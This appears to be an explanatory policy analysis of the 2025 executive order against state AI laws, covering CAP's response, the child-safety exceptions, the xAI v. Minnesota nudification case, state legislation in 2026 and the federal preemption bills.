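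Conner's warning to states still awaiting approval of their final proposals no longer applies to most of them. Roll Call reported that by September 2026 NTIA had approved almost all of the proposals and signed the awards. Illinois still had to sign its agreement, and California, whose plan NTIA had approved, was waiting for another federal agency. California has some of the country's best-known AI laws, so NTIA's approval is evidence against the idea that the administration would use the construction money as leverage. It may have helped that the Commerce Secretary had not named any states, since Conner had tied his warning to that step.

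### Are child safety and data centre laws exempt?

Shortly before Trump signed the order, David Sacks promised on social media that it would respect what he called the "4 C's": child safety, communities, creators and censorship. The promise about communities was that nobody would force a town to host a data centre it didn't want.

Conner replied that the order does not protect child safety laws, and he is right about the text. Section 8's exceptions for child safety and data centres limit only what the White House may recommend to Congress. Nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law, or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Conner points out that such a limit would have been easy to add. Bullock reads the section the same way.

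Sacks's promise on child safety was also narrower than it sounded. He said that preemption would not reach "generally applicable" state laws, such as those that make online platforms protect children from predators. A law written specifically for AI chatbots is not generally applicable, so it might fall outside the promise even though section 8 would cover it.

Defenders of the order reasonably answer that officials have discretion and would be foolish to attack child safety laws, which are popular with voters in both parties. The White House told the AP in June that it would not target laws protecting children and consumers. Bullock objects that "child safety" has no clear boundary. Many of the laws the White House most dislikes could pass as child safety laws with a little redrafting, so officials who wanted to attack those laws could not exempt the whole category.

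This happened almost immediately in Utah. HB 286, a bill by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of the most advanced AI models to publish safety and child-protection plans. On 12 February the White House sent the state Senate's majority leader a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), calling the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The memo does not mention the order, broadband money or a lawsuit. In *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), an NPR story carried by Michigan Public, Fiefia said the bill never came to a vote.

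A White House official told NPR that the administration had never told a state it could not pass child safety protections, but did not address the memo. The statement could be true in a narrow sense if the administration objected only to the bill's transparency rules. Fiefia, the bill's sponsor, had no way of knowing, because the memo called the bill unfixable without identifying which part to remove. According to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states wrote to Trump on 3 March asking for less pressure on states, and cited the order's child safety exception in support.

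Later that month the White House published the recommendation that section 8 had called for. In the four-page framework, it asks Congress to replace what it calls a patchwork of conflicting state laws with national rules. The framework's principles include protecting children from harm and consumers from the rising cost of data centres, broadly in line with the order's exceptions. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit, told NPR that a federal standard would be better than 50 state ones, but that this one "does not earn the right to replace the good work states are doing". Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's attorney general, preferred it to the ten-year moratorium of 2025, which he had found "really, genuinely scary". The framework has no legal force unless Congress acts on it, so it did not limit lawsuits or grant conditions in the meantime.

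Conner's worry about data centres has mostly not come true so far. Both Republican and Democratic states passed new restrictions on them in the first half of 2026, and federal officials do not appear to have challenged any. Brennen thinks the exceptions may even have reduced the order's chilling effect by showing lawmakers which subjects were safer. But the exceptions did not reassure everyone, and Virginia's committee shelved a bill about children and chatbots even though it was clearly a child safety measure.

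### The Minnesota case

In August the Justice Department opposed a Minnesota law that has a much stronger claim to be protecting children than Colorado's. The law, HF 1606, bans AI "nudification" tools, which can turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude, and sets a penalty of $500,000 per violation. The legislature passed the ban almost unanimously, and it took effect on 1 August. xAI, whose Grok chatbot can generate and edit images, sued the state on 27 July, arguing that the ban violates the First Amendment.

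On 18 August, the department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government comment on a case without joining it. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) quotes the main objections. The department argued that Minnesota defines intimate parts more broadly than federal law does, so its ban would cover an AI-generated image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool". It also cited Trump's order and warned that states "must be careful not to impose excessive measures" that harm national and economic security. Gizmodo noted that the department did not explicitly ask the judge to grant xAI's request for an injunction.

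The objection about definitions is fair. A ban that covers pictures of men at the pool restricts more speech than it needs to, and a legislature could narrow it while still addressing the problem. Trump signed a federal law against non-consensual AI nudes in 2025, so the filing is not a defence of such images. The national security argument is much weaker, because it is hard to see how America's position in AI depends on Minnesotans' access to nudification tools.

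Whether the ban is a child safety law depends on how broadly one uses the term. It protects real people of any age, and Minnesota described it in court as a ban on AI technology "used to create sexual images". But Mealey's *U.S. Expresses Interest In x.AI's Nudification Suit; Minnesota Moves To Dismiss* (2026) reported that the state also argued the law focuses on child pornography and revenge pornography. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, of which about 23,000, or less than 1%, were of children.

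The ban is therefore best described as a law about sexual abuse that protects children among others. The exception in Section 8 covers state laws "relating to" child safety protections, and HF 1606 would probably qualify under that loose wording. But the exception doesn't apply to the department, so it was free to intervene, and it did. Its intervention only partly supports Conner's reading of the order, because the department did not sue Minnesota or ask the court to strike the law down.

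Judge Donovan Frank refused the injunction on 4 September. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did so mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law before suing, which suggested that it faced no urgent harm. He also found that the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state. *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes him as writing that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. He did not rule on whether the ban is constitutional, so the department's arguments remain undecided. xAI appealed the same day, and MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that Minnesota could enforce the ban while the case continued.

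## What did CAP urge states to do, and how did states and other groups respond?

Conner urged states to sue over the order immediately. He wanted attorneys general of both parties to jointly challenge the whole order and seek a preliminary injunction, which would stop officials from carrying it out during the case. He thought Republicans had their own reason to join, since a future president they feared could claim the same power. He also told states to keep passing AI laws in the sessions that opened in January 2026 and to target the worst abuses, such as "being fired autonomously by an algorithm".

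States passed plenty of AI laws in 2026, but none appears to have brought the lawsuit.

Conner also said that CAP wanted Congress to write a federal framework on safety and other issues, which "may or may not eventually include" preemption. He suspected that only state laws would push Congress into writing one. In a November 2025 press release, *Congress Must Reject Effort To Block States from Regulating AI*, CAP had objected to a ban on state rules without "an adequate federal framework in place", but it did not explain what would count as adequate. Alvarez's praise for the Clean Air Act suggests that CAP would prefer a federal minimum that states could exceed. CAP does not appear to have published anything on preemption since Conner's response, although members of Congress wrote several bills in 2026 that would have tested its position.

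### The lawsuit that no state filed

Many people expected states to sue. The bipartisan National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) held a webinar on the order in January 2026. Experts there concluded that the order would probably end up in court, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) also predicted that states would sue over federal funding, but only after the administration had started suing states.

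The most likely reason there has been no suit is that federal courts decide only real disputes. Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff has standing to sue only if its injury is "actual or imminent" and not hypothetical. Ripeness is a related rule about timing. In *Texas v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court refused to decide whether the Voting Rights Act restricted a Texas law on taking over failing school districts, because Texas could not point to a district where it was likely to use that power.

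Trump's order mostly tells agencies to act later. Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, a law firm alert republished by Mondaq, that one of the big unknowns was which state laws the Commerce Department would list. A state that sued that week could not have shown that its law was a target. Because the list is still missing, a state that sued today would have much the same problem.

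*Trump v. New York* (2020) is a discouraging precedent for Conner's plan. Trump had instructed the Commerce Secretary to supply figures that would let him exclude unauthorized immigrants from the population count used to divide House seats among the states. A group of states led by New York sued. The Supreme Court called the dispute "riddled with contingencies and speculation" and ordered the case dismissed because nobody yet knew whom Trump could exclude or which states would be harmed.

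States would have had a better chance with a suit over funding. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the federal appeals court for the western states let two Californian local governments challenge an order that threatened the grants of "sanctuary" jurisdictions, even though they had not yet lost any money. The court held that the President could not withhold the grants without authority from Congress, and that a clause telling officials to follow the law did not save the order. But that order explicitly directed officials to cut off the grants. The AI order's grant provisions are more tentative, and its broadband penalty depends on the missing list.

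Conner's advice was reasonable for a state like California if the suit was about funding, but much weaker for the suit he proposed, a general challenge to the order's legality. Waiting has also done the states little harm, since officials do not appear to have withheld any money over an AI law.

### How state officials reacted

The closest thing to the joint action Conner wanted was a letter to the FCC from nearly two dozen state attorneys general. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) reports that the letter, dated 17 December 2025, warned the agency not to declare state AI laws preempted. The attorneys general predicted that courts would strike down any such ruling. They were responding to an inquiry the FCC had opened in September, before Trump signed the order. Only two of them were Republicans, so bipartisan support was limited.

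Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general, made CAP's constitutional argument in one sentence: "If Congress wants a national framework for AI, it should pass one." Five organizations of state and local officials, including NCSL and the U.S. Conference of Mayors, also responded in NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*. They said that years of hearings and careful drafting had produced bipartisan laws on subjects such as fraud, privacy and child protection.

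Republicans disagreed about whether states should regulate AI. In the week after the signing, Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said he would keep promoting his "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights". According to Levy, the proposal would have given parents control over their children's access to companion chatbots and required companies to tell consumers when they were talking to a machine. The Florida House, whose Republican speaker wanted to leave AI to Washington, refused to advance it. DeSantis answered that the federal government wasn't doing anything. In Pennsylvania, Republican state senator Tracy Pennycuick, who had helped write bills against pornographic deepfakes of children, said that "we cannot wait for Congress to act" (LexisNexis, 2025).

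In the US Senate, Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, offered to work with Trump on the federal framework. Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, said he would introduce a bill to repeal the order.

MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) treats direct pressure on Republican allies in Florida and Utah as a tactic separate from the order. The distinction is useful because the White House could have sent its memo against Utah's bill without any executive order. A Republican legislator who wants the President's goodwill may find such a memo harder to ignore than a lawsuit the state would probably win.

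Democrats in safely Democratic states had less to fear. Mary Edly-Allen, the state senator who sponsored Illinois's bill on advanced AI models, told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent."

### What states passed in 2026

State legislators introduced 1,539 AI bills in 2026 and enacted 280, or about 18 per cent, according to NCSL figures cited in *AI Regulation in 2026* (Niparko, 2026). *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by Engine, a group that lobbies for start-ups, gives a similar number of bills, spread over 45 states.

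These totals make state regulation look heavier than it is. MultiState notes that most AI laws set up study committees, offer guidelines for schools or otherwise impose no requirements on companies that develop or deploy AI. The Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank, made the same point against David Sacks, who had cited 1,200 bills as evidence that states were heading in fifty directions. It found that 136 of 1,136 bills in 2025 became law and just 26 directly regulated AI companies. This supports Conner's reply to the patchwork argument better than anything he offered himself. The 2025 figures are MultiState's, so the apparent doubling to 280 laws in 2026 may partly reflect a different way of counting.

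Illinois passed probably the most ambitious of the new laws, SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists it as enacted by August. Like earlier laws in California and New York, it requires developers of the largest models to have protocols for preventing a catastrophe, such as a biological attack, a power outage or a large-scale hack. The Illinois law adds a requirement that an independent auditor review whether each developer follows its own protocols. A company with weak protocols could presumably pass the audit by following them, so the requirement does more to keep developers honest than to raise safety standards. Nearly every legislator in both parties voted for the bill six months after Trump had told states to hold back, and it resembles the kind of law he had attacked in the leaked draft of the order.

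Chatbots were the most popular subject. California and New York, both under Democratic control, had passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. By Brennen's count, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed such laws or similar ones in 2026. Connecticut's law bars companion chatbots from talking to anyone under 18 unless the company has programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behaviour and has given parents tools to manage the child's use. Connecticut, Washington and Utah also required developers to embed data in images and video showing whether AI created or altered them.

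States made less progress on CAP's own example, dismissal by algorithm. In June California's legislature was considering a "No Robo Bosses Act", which would stop employers from relying solely on AI to fire or discipline workers. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, had vetoed a similar bill in October 2025. In its December summary of the year's laws, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, mentions new Californian rules on chatbots and digital replicas of people but not this bill (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). Connecticut took a milder approach, requiring employers to tell workers and job applicants when they are dealing with an AI system.

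### Did the order make the bills narrower?

Many of the 2026 bills were narrower than those of a few years earlier. Engine says broad frameworks covering every industry "lost ground" to rules for particular products and uses, and Colorado's replacement of its 2024 act is the clearest example. Someone looking only at 2026 might attribute this change to the order.

*The State of State AI* (Gluck, Do and Rice, 2025) found in October 2025 that lawmakers were already moving away from sweeping frameworks and towards narrower bills about transparency, so the December order could not have started that change. Levy attributes it to governors, who had vetoed or otherwise stopped the broader bills because they thought them too hard on the industry. In Colorado, the pressure came from the state's Democratic governor.

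The order may have had a small effect, as it did in Virginia, and section 8 gave sponsors a reason to choose child safety. But parents' worries about chatbots would have made that subject attractive anyway. The order did not deter states from taking up AI legislation. Justine Gluck, policy director of the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, told the AP that legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the year before.

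### Groups that agreed with CAP

Several advocacy groups published separate statements criticizing the order in December 2025, and none appears to have worked with CAP to oppose it. CAP's closest tie is to LawAI, whose legal analysis Conner quotes.

Two of the groups made arguments very close to Conner's. In Route Fifty's *Trump AI preemption order likely to face legal challenges* (2025), Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safeguards, called the commerce clause theory "flimsy" and said venture capitalists had "cooked up" the argument. In Route Fifty's *States will keep pushing AI laws despite Trump's efforts to stop them* (2025), Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said there was "no doubt" that the order was meant to chill oversight. Hall also could not imagine legislators giving up,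 and most kept pursuing AI laws.

The Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, agreed that the threats were indefensible but thought they were weak, telling courts and state governments that the order "can't do much" to stop states from enacting and enforcing AI safety laws. Conner's warning that the order was dangerous may have been the wrong message for legislators who were already nervous. If the aim was to keep them legislating, the Brennan Center's reassurance was probably more useful, and it better matched what happened outside Virginia.

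Other groups relied less on the Constitution. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design, based its argument on harm that people had already suffered. *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* cites fraud, fears about jobs, and the cases of Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, two teenagers who the group argues were coached towards suicide by chatbots. This argument would hold even if the order were lawful, and it would apply equally to an act of Congress that blocked state laws without replacing them. But it doesn't establish that any particular state law would have prevented those deaths.

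Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, objected that the White House's March framework had no general privacy protections and did not deal with AI's use of personal data, Government Technology reported.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also criticized the order, even though it supports preempting state AI laws. CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* calls preemption "a worthwhile goal" that could relieve real burdens on innovation. But it objects to the lawsuits and funding threats as legally questionable and needlessly antagonistic, and argues that the United States cannot promote a common approach to AI abroad without having legislated at home. This criticism is harder for the White House to dismiss than CAP's because it can't be attributed to a preference for state regulation.

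### The case for a pause

On 28 January 2026 a coalition of groups also wrote to members of Congress to urge them to temporarily preempt "certain" state AI laws. The text appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) and Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026); both organizations favour free markets. The coalition argued that Congress has often used preemption to give an important industry one predictable standard, that fragmented rules threaten national security, and that a pause would give Congress time to write a lasting framework.

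CAP can't object to this on constitutional grounds, because the coalition was asking Congress, the right branch of government. They disagree about who gains from delay. While state laws are in force, AI companies need Congress to act, which gives them a reason to accept some federal regulation in exchange for uniform rules. Once Congress has suspended those laws, the companies can wait, at least until the pause is about to expire. Conner's remark that state action may be the only thing that moves Congress is an argument against any pause that comes before the federal framework. The coalition's best answer is that start-ups have to pay for lawyers while they wait for Congress, and small companies can't do that for years as easily as large ones.

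The Progressive Policy Institute, a centre-left think tank close to moderate Democrats, has proposed a three-year moratorium. Some on the right accept CAP's main condition. In *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the White House framework, describes a consensus that there should be no preemption without a national framework. It admits that this left open what the national framework should contain.

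A few groups supported the order itself. The Consumer Choice Center's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework* praised it as a response to more than 1,100 state bills in 2025, nearly a quarter of which came from New York, California, Colorado and Illinois. That concentration weakens the idea that companies face fifty conflicting sets of rules, though a few large states can set the rules for everyone if companies find it cheaper to build one product for the whole country.

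### Preemption in Congress

Blackburn published the first text for a federal framework, a wide-ranging bill on consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property. On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, the proposal that drew the most argument over state laws. It would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it paired preemption with federal requirements for the most advanced models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* identifies as the part that mattered most to many companies.

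Even so, the draft drew immediate opposition. On 16 June more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption, arguing that a freeze would limit their ability to act while AI was advancing quickly. They included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). This was much closer to the bipartisan front Conner had imagined than any state response to the order. Legislators could join without proving an injury in court, and an act of Congress would have threatened their laws far more than the order did. In *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026), Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank, concluded that preemption would need a deal between the parties even with all three branches of government involved.

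Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the parts about advanced models and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Illinois had just adopted the idea of audits, and the bill would extend it nationwide.

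The sponsors also narrowed the preemption, which won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft but endorsed the bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. But ARI objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would still override state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. CAP could support a bill like this without contradicting anything Conner wrote, but it would have to decide whether audits and incident reports are worth losing stricter state laws.

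Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws in exchange for tougher federal rules, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models.

Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and will take control in January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, but think the change could bring a federal standard. Axios predicted in June that if Democrats retook the House, they would probably start from their own framework rather than the deal Trahan had struck with Obernolte.
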